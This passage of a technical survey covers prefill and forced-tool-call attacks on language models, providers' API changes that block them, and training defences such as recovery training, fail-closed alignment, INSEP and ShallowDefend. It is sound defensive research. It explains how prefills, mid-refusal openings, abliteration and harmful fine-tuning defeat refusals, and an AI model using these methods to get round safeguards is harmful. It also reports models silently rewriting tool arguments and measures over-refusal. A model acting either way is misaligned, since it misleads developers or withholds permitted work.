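A developer who needs forced calls or strict arguments can give the model a valid way to refuse. The developer can add a `decline` tool with a text field for the reason. This works under `any` or `required`, but not when the request names a different tool. The developer can also add a status field to the tool itself, with the values "proceed" and "decline".

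The position of the status field matters because the model writes tokens in order. If the status comes first, the model decides whether to decline before it writes any arguments. If the status comes last, the arguments already written make the model more likely to go ahead, though the executor can still read the status before acting. The executor also has to do nothing when the status is "decline". Otherwise, an email tool might send the refusal to the recipient.

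Adding a `decline` option doesn't mean that a model will choose it. Suppose that, once a forced call has opened, the model gives 6% probability to the token for the deletion tool, 2% to the token for `decline`, and the rest to tokens that the grammar blocks. Constrained decoding removes the blocked tokens and rescales the others, so deletion ends up with 6/8, or 75%, and `decline` with 25%. A model's strong preference for refusing in prose doesn't make it more likely to choose `decline` unless it also connects that option with refusal. Training or instructions in the tool description could create that connection.

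The evidence that models would use such an option is indirect. Wu and colleagues added a warning that asked the model to check the function and, if it was harmful, return an apology in the argument. When they put the warning in the function description, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 0% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 86% to 0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 100% to 10% for an older GPT-4. When they put it at the end of the user's message, the success rate for GPT-4o was still 50%. So these models could refuse inside an argument when the prompt told them how. But Wu and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the warning or report how many harmless calls the warning would have stopped.

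Models sometimes resist, without being told to, by changing what they write in a tool call's argument. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o write a post discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it, and a respectful message when the task was an insult. A model can only do this if the tool has a free-text field. It also creates a problem for developers, because the call looks successful and the executor publishes something that nobody asked for. An explicit `decline` value would leave a clear record.

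An attacker who writes the schema can leave out the option to refuse, so on an open API this option protects only if the provider adds it to every forced call. A user can't remove it in an application where the developer writes the tool list.

A direct test could borrow its design from *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions whose four options are all harmful. One condition adds a fifth option, "I refuse to answer." Another instead adds a safety instruction to the system prompt. A tool-call version would run each forced call with and without a `decline` value, and with and without instructions on when to use it. It would also need harmless requests, to detect a model that declines whenever it can.

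## What providers have changed in their APIs

In 2026 Anthropic removed prefill from its new models, then removed forced tool calls from most of the models that followed. It also began checking whether callers had altered the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic has published dates for all three changes and reasons for two of them. Other providers document their positions less fully, and several still offer prefill.

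### The end of prefill on Claude

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without support for prefill. If the last message in a request has the assistant role, the API returns a 400 (invalid request) error with an instruction to end with a user message. The model never receives the prefill, so this defense doesn't depend on the model's training.

Anthropic's API rejects prefills for every model from Claude 4.6 onwards, whether or not thinking is on, according to *Thinking*, the company's guide to the reasoning Claude does before it answers. The smallest models changed last, with Haiku 5.5 on 7 October.

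Some older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, still accept prefills when thinking is off. Sonnet 4.5 does too, but Anthropic scheduled it for retirement on 30 November 2026. A retired model can remain available elsewhere. Anthropic removed Sonnet 4 from its API in June, but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists it as still available on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Do prefilled it on Google's service. An attacker can still find a Claude model that accepts prefills, though not one of the more capable recent ones.

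Anthropic's release note and the later migration guides for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 give no reason for the change. A conflict between prefill and thinking may be part of the reason, since Anthropic already prohibited combining them on earlier models. It can't be the whole reason, because Haiku 5.5 rejects a prefill even with thinking turned off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*.

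Safety is another plausible reason for the change, though Anthropic doesn't state it in its guides. Anthropic measures prefill susceptibility before it releases a model. Its Sonnet 5.5 guide also lists "unwanted refusals" among the problems that developers used prefill to solve, so the company knew that prefill could suppress refusals.

### The end of forced tool calls

Forced tool calls remained available for nearly seven months longer, until Claude Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026 as the first model to reject them. A request that sets tool choice to `any` or to a named tool gets a 400 error, while `auto` and `none` work as before.

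Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* gives the quality of tool-call arguments as the reason for the change. Fable 5.1 always thinks before it acts, and a forced call would skip that step, so the model would do its reasoning inside the arguments instead. A tool that expects a finished summary, for example, might also receive rough notes.

This explanation fits some models better than others. Fable 5 also always thinks, but it still accepts forced calls. Sonnet 5.5 lets developers turn off the thinking that comes before a reply, but it rejects forced calls, and its migration guide gives no separate reason. Anthropic seems to have decided model by model, with always-on thinking as only one factor.

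Anthropic removed support for forced tool calls in Opus 5.5 three weeks after doing so in Fable 5.1, according to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and in Sonnet 5.5 six days later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the limits on prefill and forced tool calls as unchanged in the November models. Of the autumn releases, only Haiku 5.5 still accepts forced tool calls.

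The table shows which Claude models accept each feature. The last column shows whether the API checks for edits to the conversation before a thinking block and acts on them by default.

| Model | Launched | Accepts prefill | Accepts forced calls | Acts on edited history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | If thinking is off | If thinking is off | No |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | No | Yes, unless the request sets a thinking budget | No |
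| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | April and May 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | June and July 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No | No | For newer accounts |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | No | No | For newer accounts |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | No | No | For newer accounts |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | No | Yes | For newer accounts |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | No | No | For all accounts |

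Whatever Anthropic's motive, ending forced calls restores two points at which the model can refuse, during its reasoning and in its first words. The benefit could be large, since Wu and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o almost always failed once they stopped forcing the call. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model from another company, and callers who want to force a call from Claude can still use Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.

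### How preserved thinking works

Callers send Claude's earlier thinking blocks back along with the rest of the conversation. The readable part of a block is at most a summary written by a different model. The full reasoning is encrypted in a field called the signature. The server decrypts the signature to recover the original reasoning and check that Claude produced it. If the readable part was originally empty, the server ignores anything the caller writes there.

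An attacker can write the start of an open-weight model's reasoning, which Struppek and colleagues found effective on several models. A caller can't do this with Claude's reasoning because they can't produce a valid signature for it.

Preserved thinking, introduced with Fable 5.1, also ties each block to the conversation that produced it. It works in five steps:

1. The caller sends a system prompt, a list of tools and some messages. Claude returns a thinking block along with its reply.
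2. The caller adds a new message and sends everything back, including the block.
3. The API compares everything before the block with what was there when Claude produced it. This covers the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message, and Anthropic calls it the prefix check.
4. If nothing has changed, Claude can use its earlier reasoning.
5. If something has changed, the API either returns a 400 error or drops the block and lets Claude answer without it.

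An edit invalidates only the thinking blocks that come after it. In the backup example, the agent thinks, lists the folder, receives the result, thinks again and answers. If the caller then changes the result to show a second copy of the backup, the second thinking block fails the check, but the first is still valid because it came before the result.

The check applies to content, so a caller can, for example, replace the link to an image as long as the new link leads to exactly the same file. Callers can also delete thinking blocks in order, starting with the oldest, but deleting one from the middle invalidates every block after it. Adding messages to the end never causes a failure.

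The `prefix_mismatch_behavior` setting determines what happens after a failed check. Its values are `error` and `drop_block`, and Fable 5.2 uses `error` by default. Resending the same request won't help, because the mismatch is still there. With `drop_block`, the response can include a list of the blocks the API removed.

Two other rules remove thinking blocks without causing an error. The first depends on the model. Each Claude model can use thinking from only some other models, and only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can use blocks that either of them produced. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the API leaves out Fable's reasoning. If it later returns to Fable 5.2, the model can use that reasoning again, provided the caller kept the blocks.

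The second rule is that blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or a linked account.

#### Which accounts it covers

For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the prefix check applies to every account. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On older accounts, the API acts on a mismatch only if the customer enables this in the request. The same cutoff date applies to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

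Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about Mythos 5.1. The September launch page describes the model as exempt from the check, while later pages list it among the models with preserved thinking.

#### Why Anthropic introduced it

Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* says the company made the change to protect against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning because it is especially useful for distillation, but a caller could get Claude to print it in readable form by editing the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic describes this as a common technique in large distillation campaigns, some of which use thousands of fake accounts. It applied the change to new accounts first because most of the abuse came from them.

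Tying each thinking block to one account also protects private information that the block may contain but that a person reading the transcript can't see. Someone who obtains a leaked transcript can't use another account to recover the reasoning in it. The rule also stops distillers from moving their collected transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

The check modestly reduces harmful compliance, though that isn't among the stated reasons for it. Suppose Claude has reasoned that a temporary folder is safe to delete. On Fable 5.2, a caller can't copy that reasoning into a conversation about deleting the company's only backup, because the earlier messages no longer match.

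### Assistant text without a thinking block

Anthropic doesn't say outright whether it authenticates assistant text that has no thinking block. Its documentation strongly suggests that it doesn't.

The clearest evidence is in Anthropic's technical guide *Preserved thinking* (not the help-centre article of the same title). The guide allows another company's model to take a turn in a conversation with Claude. The developer appends that turn as ordinary text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier thinking stays valid. Anthropic's server has no signature for verifying what the other model wrote.

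Claude's turns don't need a thinking block. Anthropic publishes a sample request to Fable 5.1 with an assistant message that gives a three-step plan for moving a database. The message has no thinking block or signature, so a caller could have written it.

A caller can also edit genuine conversation history by removing some of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic tells developers who remove a password or other secret from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the secret first appeared. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it means the check protects the thinking blocks and not the conversation as a whole.

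Even a valid thinking block shows only that nothing before it has changed since Claude produced the block, not that Claude wrote the earlier assistant text. If a caller invents the folder listing in the backup example before Claude's first response, all later thinking blocks will pass the check, because the listing was already there when Claude produced them.

Preserved thinking therefore doesn't seem to stop a caller from writing harmful turns in Claude's name, as another model did in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5. The model still has to notice that it didn't write those turns, or refuse even if it doesn't notice.

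A provider could close this gap by storing the conversation on its own servers. Anthropic has offered something close to this since 2 November 2026 in a beta feature called message threads, which stores the conversation so that the caller sends only new messages. Anthropic presents the feature as a way to make requests smaller and replies faster. It is optional, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so an attacker can still send a full history.

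### Where other providers stand

OpenAI's newer models already lacked prefill in early 2025, a year before Anthropic began to remove it. OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic block prefill, according to Do, who also found that Microsoft Azure accepted requests with prefills for two OpenAI models, though the responses may not have continued from them. Developers therefore have to check both the model and the service that provides it.

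Sources differ on whether Amazon Bedrock blocks prefills. Do describes it as blocking them. AWS's *Extended thinking* gave a narrower rule in January 2026, that Claude on Bedrock doesn't support prefills or forced tool calls when thinking is on. This implies that both features worked with thinking off. Amazon may have tightened its rules afterwards, or Do may have tested only models for which Bedrock rejects prefills.

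Companies that host open-weight models often advertise prefill as a feature, and anyone who runs their own server can decide whether to allow it.

| Provider or server | Position on prefill | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rejects it for Claude 4.6 and later models | February to November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Doesn't allow it on models after GPT-3.5 Turbo | Early 2025, and Do in 2026 |
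| Microsoft Azure | Accepted the requests for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, possibly without continuing the prefill | Do, 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Accepted it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | Do, 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Blocks it, according to Do; AWS rules it out for Claude when thinking is on | January 2026, and Do later in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Accepts it with a flag, as a beta feature | July 2024 |
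| Huawei Cloud | Accepts it for DeepSeek V3.2 | August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Accepts it with a flag, including on Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Accepts it with a flag, but not in thinking mode | 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Accepts it with a flag | Undated guide |
| vLLM, on a person's own server | Leaves it to the caller's settings, and by default closes the message | 2026 |

The Google row is the least certain guide to current practice, because both of the models that Do tested there are old.

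Fewer providers have stopped offering forced tool calls. OpenAI's `required` setting and vLLM's equivalent still force a call, so Anthropic's September change is unusual among the services covered here.

Do recommends that any team deploying a model check whether its API layer controls the order of messages. On a self-hosted server, a short piece of code in front of the model can enforce this by rejecting any request that ends with an assistant message. That would also block legitimate uses, such as finishing an answer that hit its length limit, so the team first needs to find out whether its own applications depend on prefill.

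### What broke

The end of forced tool calls caused problems for software that translates between providers. LiteLLM converts OpenAI's `required` setting to Anthropic's `any`, so it warned users that a request that worked on Fable 5 would fail on Fable 5.1 even if they changed only the model's name. The error message may refer to a setting that isn't in the developer's code.

Preserved thinking affects more complicated agents, because many of them rewrite their own history. Anthropic expects the most common problem to be compaction, in which an agent replaces old messages with a summary to save space. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, says that replacing the entire conversation with one summary and a new user message never fails the check. Summarising the older messages while keeping recent ones word for word can fail, because the recent turns may contain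 thinking blocks that depended on the text the summary replaced.

Some agents fail the check through unintended edits. A program might add a reminder to an old message and remove it on the next request, or rebuild its system prompt with the current time. Others load their tool list from an outside server. If that list changes between requests, Fable 5.2 treats the change as an edit, though Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 don't.

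Anthropic and OpenRouter suggest using `drop_block` to look for these problems. A developer runs a session with the setting on, reads the list of removed blocks and fixes whatever caused each mismatch. Anthropic advises against leaving the setting on permanently, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning may use many more tokens. Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, manage the history for their users and need no changes.

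### What replaces prefill and forced calls

Anthropic suggests a different replacement for each purpose that prefill served:

| What the prefill was for | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Getting a particular format | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of values |
| Skipping the introduction | A system prompt that asks for a direct answer |
| Avoiding unwanted refusals | Clear instructions in the user's message |
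| Continuing an interrupted answer | The unfinished text in a user message, with a request to continue |
| Reminding the model of context | The reminder in a user message |

Structured outputs make Claude follow a schema that the developer supplies, in its reply (JSON outputs) or in a tool's arguments (strict tool use). For the multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, a developer could define one field that accepts only the letters of the answer choices. The program would then get a letter without writing the start of Claude's answer.

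For tool calls, Anthropic recommends `auto`, strict tool use and an instruction that names the tool. A weather application that used to force `get_weather` would now add a sentence to the user's message telling Claude to use `get_weather`. If Claude makes the call, the arguments will fit the schema. But Claude can also reply in text, so the application has to handle a response without a tool call. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 follows such instructions reliably, but doesn't give a success rate.

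When an application needs Claude to call a particular tool, Anthropic suggests adding a system message after the latest user message. The message should name the tool, state that this turn requires calling it, and tell Claude to begin its response with that call. The earlier thinking blocks stay valid because the new message goes at the end.

Strict tool use has limits. A request to Sonnet 5.5 can include at most 20 strict tools, the schema can use only some features of JSON Schema, and Anthropic's ready-made tools for controlling a computer or browser don't accept the strict setting. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs on Fable 5.2, so they have to check the arguments in their own code.

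These replacements also differ in how much freedom they leave the model. An instruction to use a tool leaves Claude free to refuse in text. A JSON output leaves less room to refuse, especially if the schema has no free-text field, though the model can still think before it fills in the fields. The `decline` value described earlier would help here too.

### Asking for an opening instead of writing it

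For harmless requests, instructing a model to begin its reply with certain words often gives the same result as prefilling them. With an instruction, though, the model produces the first token itself instead of receiving it from the caller.

With a prefill, the caller does. With an instruction s, the requested words are part of the input, and the model still chooses every token of its reply:

y₁ ~ P( · | x, s)

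If the model thinks first, the reasoning r also comes before that choice, which becomes

y₁ ~ P( · | x, s, r)

Instructing a model to begin its reply with certain words works nearly as well as prefilling them, except when the model has a reason to refuse. Suppose a developer wants every reply to begin with "Here is the file:". A prefill puts those words there every time, whatever the user asks for. An instruction might succeed 99% of the time for an ordinary file but only 3% of the time for working malicious code (both figures are illustrative), because the model usually starts with a refusal instead.

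A developer can also move the unfinished text of an interrupted answer into a user message. The model then receives the text as a quotation from the user and begins a new turn. An attacker can still present an invented harmful passage as an unfinished answer, but the model can start its reply by declining to continue it. A filter that reads only user messages will also check the passage, which it would have missed in an assistant message.

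Text in the request can still push a model towards a compliant opening. Qi and colleagues did this by adding strings to harmful requests. They found the strings with an automated search, so a plain instruction would probably be less effective. Newer models may resist both better.

Honest developers lose a little reliability. Claude may occasionally add a greeting the developer told it to leave out, or answer a weather question from memory instead of calling the tool. Code that relied on the first few characters of a reply now has to check them.

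## Training models to stop after a harmful opening

An API can reject prefills, but callers may still be able to force tool calls or invent earlier turns, and people who run a model themselves can still prefill its responses. Developers can also train the model to recover and refuse after a harmful opening. This means raising h, the per-token chance of recovery defined earlier, at the later positions that ordinary safety training barely changes.

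### What a recovery example contains

Qi and colleagues proposed the standard method in the same 2024 paper that introduced shallow alignment. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The trainer puts the first k tokens of the harmful answer into the assistant's turn and trains the model to continue with the refusal. The resulting text reads strangely because the harmful instructions break off mid-sentence and an apology follows.

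Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, reuse the method with its original settings. Training minimises

L = α · E[ −log P(r | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

where ŷ₁ to ŷₖ are the harmful opening, x′ and y′ are a harmless request and a normal answer to it, and E is an average over training examples.

The first term of the loss is computed only on the refusal's tokens, with the harmful opening as context. If the loss included the opening's tokens, training would also make the model more likely to write harmful answers.

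In half of the harmful examples, the length of the harmful opening, k, is 0, which makes them ordinary refusals and preserves the model's normal behaviour. In the other half, k is equally likely to be any length from 1 to 100. Each of these lengths therefore appears in 0.5% of the examples, or about 1.3 times in one pass through the 256 harmful requests. The model can't learn each length separately, so it has to learn a more general tendency to stop after a harmful opening.

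The weight α is 0.2, so the harmless examples get four times the weight of the harmful ones. Without the harmless examples, the model could reduce the loss by refusing everything. They also train it to continue harmless openings, because every token of a normal answer continues the tokens before it. Fang and colleagues generate the normal answers with the original model to preserve its general abilities.

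The method worked well against the attack it was designed for. When the attack forced the first 40 tokens of the response, Qi and colleagues cut its success rate on the chat version of Llama-2-7B from 57.0% of requests to 4.5%. Fang and colleagues cut the rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 68.5% to 0.6%. Both tests used openings no longer than those in training.

### Longer openings and openings in other places

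Lyu and colleagues tested recovery training on longer openings. They trained with harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens and tested with 25 to 100. For comparison, they also trained a copy of Llama-2-7B on the same refusals without any harmful openings. The figures are attack success rates, as shares of requests:

| Model | Training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
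| Llama-2-7B | Refusals only | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Recovery | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Recovery | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |

Training on more ordinary refusals doesn't solve the problem, since the rate in the first row stays above 75%. Recovery training helps at every length, but it helps less as the opening gets longer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate jumps from 4.2% to 20.6% just past the length used in training. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens would probably extend this limit, but a deep prefill can be many hundreds of tokens long.

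An attacker can also write the start of a refusal and then switch to harmful text. Against this attack, with 100 harmful tokens, the recovery-trained Llama-2-7B complied with 34.3% of requests. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a different kind of training example. They take a refusal, pick 32 random places in it, and at each place cut it off and add 50 harmful tokens. They then train on the place where the current model most favours continuing the harmful text. Their score for this is

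Φ = (average log-probability per token of the harmful continuation) − (the same for the likeliest of four stock refusals)

This training cut the success rate of the mid-refusal attack from 34.3% to 5.9%. Against plain prefills of 100 tokens, it did about as well as recovery training on Llama-2-7B (21.2%), better on Llama-3.1-8B (23.1%), and worse on Gemma-2-9B (29.2%). Each kind of training protects best against harmful text in the places it covered, so a developer would probably want to mix the two.

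### Fail-closed alignment

Recovery training shows the model the attack. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead try to make refusal itself harder to switch off. In many models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the hidden states, and subtracting each hidden state's component along this direction is enough to stop the model refusing. Coalson and Hong train models to have several independent directions that can each cause a refusal. They repeat three steps ten times:

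1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction, and all those found in earlier rounds, at every layer and token.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

For a hidden state v, the removal step computes

v − QQᵀv

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. The harmful examples are 5,000 requests with the original model's own refusals. A KL divergence term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on 4,700 harmless requests.

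The extra directions seem to act as backups. Removing all ten from the trained Llama3-8B raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. In a version trained with only the latest direction removed each time, the same test raised the rate to 97%.

This training includes no harmful openings, so these models haven't been trained on prefill attacks. Coalson and Hong tested five models on 200 harmful requests, supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply. Average attack success across all models and lengths fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama3-8B still complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of requests, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the 21.7% average.

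Llama3-8B was also the most resistant of the five trained models to six other jailbreaks, which succeeded against it only 0.5% of the time on average. A developer who tested only those jailbreaks would have thought it the safest of the five. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training against prefills.

In the three resistant models, the rates barely changed as the prefill grew from 5 to 25 tokens. This is weak evidence about deep prefills, because the prefills contained only an agreement to help, not the first lines of a harmful answer. The prefills were also fixed in advance, while three of the six jailbreak methods involved searching for weaknesses in the defended model. An attacker who adapted the prefill to the model might succeed more often, as Struppek and colleagues did against GPT-OSS-120B.

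Coalson and Hong didn't include recovery training in their prefill test, but they did measure each method's side effects. The first three columns of figures show over-refusal on 50 harmless requests that sound harmful, so each request counts for two percentage points. The last three show conversation quality from 0 to 10.

| Model | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, recovery | Over-refusal, fail-closed | Quality, original | Quality, recovery | Quality, fail-closed |
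|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28% | 70% | 54% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 2% | 74% | 8% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2% | 60% | 12% | 6.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 0% | 24% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 2% | 4% | 7.0 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

Recovery training made three of the five models refuse most of these harmless requests. On Gemma2-9B, it left over-refusal and conversation quality unchanged, but average accuracy on six general ability tests fell from 67.5% to 51.4%. It also did little to protect that model, cutting the six jailbreaks' average success rate only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Fail-closed alignment had smaller side effects on most models. Its measured over-refusal may be too low, though, because its training set included 200 other requests from the same benchmark.

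### INSEP and varied openings

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly aims to stop abliteration, an attack that edits an open-weight model's parameters to permanently remove the refusal direction. Its training makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along that direction, which makes the direction harder for an attacker to find. The training also includes a recovery term, which uses a wider range of openings than earlier work did.

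Training uses 86 compliant openings, which range from formal to terse and include the starts of lists, headings and blocks of code. At every training step, each harmful request is paired with a random opening, and the model is trained to continue with the original model's refusal. The test uses different openings in two formats, a sentence of agreement and a document title, to check whether the model has learned more than a list of phrases.

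A classifier scored the harm in each reply from 0 to 1. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the average score under prefill attacks fell from 0.339 to 0.036. These scores aren't attack success rates, so they can't be compared with the percentages above.

Brugere and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method missing:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average harm under prefill |
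|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.101 |
| Full INSEP | 0.022 |
| INSEP without the recovery term | 0.062 |
| INSEP without the loss that makes requests overlap | 0.010 |

The recovery term does more to protect against prefills than the overlap loss, which may even weaken that protection slightly. Other defences can use the term too. ReFAT, a defence against abliteration, had raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm score under prefill to 0.532. Adding the recovery term lowered it to 0.199, which was still higher than the score with no defence.

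The test openings were new to the model but short, so INSEP's results don't show how it handles a long harmful passage. The openings also didn't adapt to the defence. One attacker, which edited the parameters of Llama-3.2-1B, was given more freedom in making those edits. It looked for the refusal direction at the last five tokens of the prompt, while INSEP had protected only the last one. This raised the worst-case harm score from about 0.15 to 0.33, and training on all five positions lowered it to 0.13.

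INSEP's side effects are usually small. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test didn't fall. The worst case was Phi-4, which refused 21.7% of harmless requests after training. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's hidden states during training, had the lowest average harm under prefill, at 0.003. But the version of Llama-3.2-1B trained this way refused 87% of harmless requests, so its low harm score doesn't show that the defence is useful.

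### ShallowDefend and an explicit decision

The first part of a response has the most influence, so *ShallowDefend* has the model start each response with two lines. The first is about the user's intent, and the second gives the model's decision, either COMPLY or REFUSE. The rest of the response then has to follow that decision.

The researchers trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on conversations already known to be harmful or harmless. The simpler of their two rewards only checks whether the model's last decision matches the known answer, so it needs no judge model. The other uses a judge and also allows the model to redirect a harmful request. With the simpler reward, the share of safe replies to multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B.

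An attacker who can write in the assistant's turn can also write the decision. The researchers place this attacker outside their threat model, but they ran two tests of such an attack on 104 final turns of harmful conversations.

In the first test, the researchers overwrote the model's decision. When they forced REFUSE, even models with no training in the format always gave safe replies. When they forced COMPLY, the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models still mostly refused. Forcing COMPLY made almost no difference to the Llama model trained with the simpler reward. So training affected the replies as well as the choice of label.

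The second test forced REFUSE and then added the first tokens of a harmful reply. A few of these tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama resisted short openings well but became gradually less safe as the openings got longer. The trained Qwen3 was only slightly safer than its untrained version, and with longer openings the two were about equally unsafe. Neither test combined a forced COMPLY with a harmful opening, which is the obvious attack for someone who knows how the defence works.

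The main drawback is over-refusal. With the simpler reward, refusals on one set of harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3. On a harder set, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed, but those tests bypassed the chat template and the decision format, so they couldn't detect any harm caused by the format itself.

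### What a recovery example for an agent would look like

These methods train and test models on text replies, and their results may not carry over to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues found that training on written refusals reduced harmful calls in three small models but damaged ordinary tool use in four others. Their training examples had no harmful openings, so the results don't show whether a model would learn to abandon a call it had already begun.

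A recovery example for an agent would contain the tool list, a harmful request, an unfinished harmful call and a safe ending. The ending is the hard part because the model can apologise in text, but an apology inside a call may break the JSON. Constrained decoding prevents broken JSON, and some executors might try to repair it.

For the backup example, the developer could reserve a file name such as `__declined__` and have the executor reject any path that contains it. If the attacker has fixed the first 18 tokens, the training example would be:

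```
Opening (ignored by the loss):
{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "/srv/backups

Target (counted in the loss):
/__declined__"}}
```

The marker that closes the call follows the target. The whole call is valid JSON, so it also works under a schema that accepts any string as the path. An executor without the special rule looks for a file that doesn't exist and deletes nothing. This is safer than adding a "decline" status after the path, because an executor that ignored the status would delete the whole backup folder.

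The target has to change with the length of the opening:

| Tokens already fixed | Target |
|---|---|
| 0 | An ordinary refusal in text |
| 1 to 5 | A call to a `decline` tool |
| 6 to 14 | The named tool, with the reserved name as its path |
| 15 to 21 | The unfinished path, extended with the reserved name |

After token 22, the call is complete except for its closing marker, and only the executor can reliably stop it. A trainer should therefore sample k from 0 to 21 for this call, since sampling up to 100 would mostly produce finished calls. The model would learn mostly from the token where the reserved name begins, because the brackets after it are easy to predict.

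Harmless examples matter even more for tool calls than for text, because honest developers often force tool calls and a harmless deletion can begin with the same tokens as a harmful one. Each harmful example should have a harmless counterpart with the same tools and opening but a different request. For instance, the user might have three other copies of the backup and want to delete the oldest. The training target would then be the real file name. Without these pairs, the model could learn to spoil every deletion that starts with a forced opening.

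The test set should include tools the model hasn't seen in training, and templates that put the arguments before the function name. The tester should also assume that the attacker knows the reserved name. On an open API, the attacker could write a schema that excludes that name, so the provider would have to reject schemas that leave the model no way to decline.

Tool calls need a different ending when their contents are harmful in themselves, such as a call to an email tool that contains a half-written fraudulent message. The attacker may only want the text and never send it. The model should stop adding anything the attacker could use and close the message with a short refusal. This kind of recovery matters most against people who run their own executor, because they can ignore a reserved name.

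### Open-weight models and removal by fine-tuning

Recovery training matters most for open-weight models, where the only remaining safeguards are those in the parameters. But anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, and a fairly small amount of training can remove this safeguard.

Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps, both undefended and with each of seven defences. They compared the resulting harm scores with those from the most damaging parameter edit. These are four of the results:

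| Defence | Harm after fine-tuning | Harm after the worst parameter edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.705 | 0.286 |

After fine-tuning, all seven defended models were within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four were worse. Booster is designed specifically to resist harmful fine-tuning. INSEP blocked most of the damage from parameter edits but almost none from fine-tuning. These results come from only one small model and one fine-tuning setup, but the defences did so little that larger models probably have the same problem.

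Fine-tuning undoes recovery training, probably because both change the model's next-token probabilities and the attacker's fine-tuning comes last. Once the model complies with harmful requests directly, the attacker no longer needs a prefill.

Only one person has to do this work, because others can then download the altered copy. Recovery training therefore does little against someone willing to look for one.

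Recovery training should help more where a company hosts an open-weight model and accepts prefills, as DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud do, because the caller can choose the opening but can't change the parameters. The host could add this training itself, since Fang and colleagues needed only 256 harmful examples and a small set of added parameters. It would first have to check how many harmless requests the new version refuses, because the same method raised over-refusal on Llama3-8B from 2% to 74% in Coalson and Hong's tests.

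## Detecting harm and restoring refusal during generation

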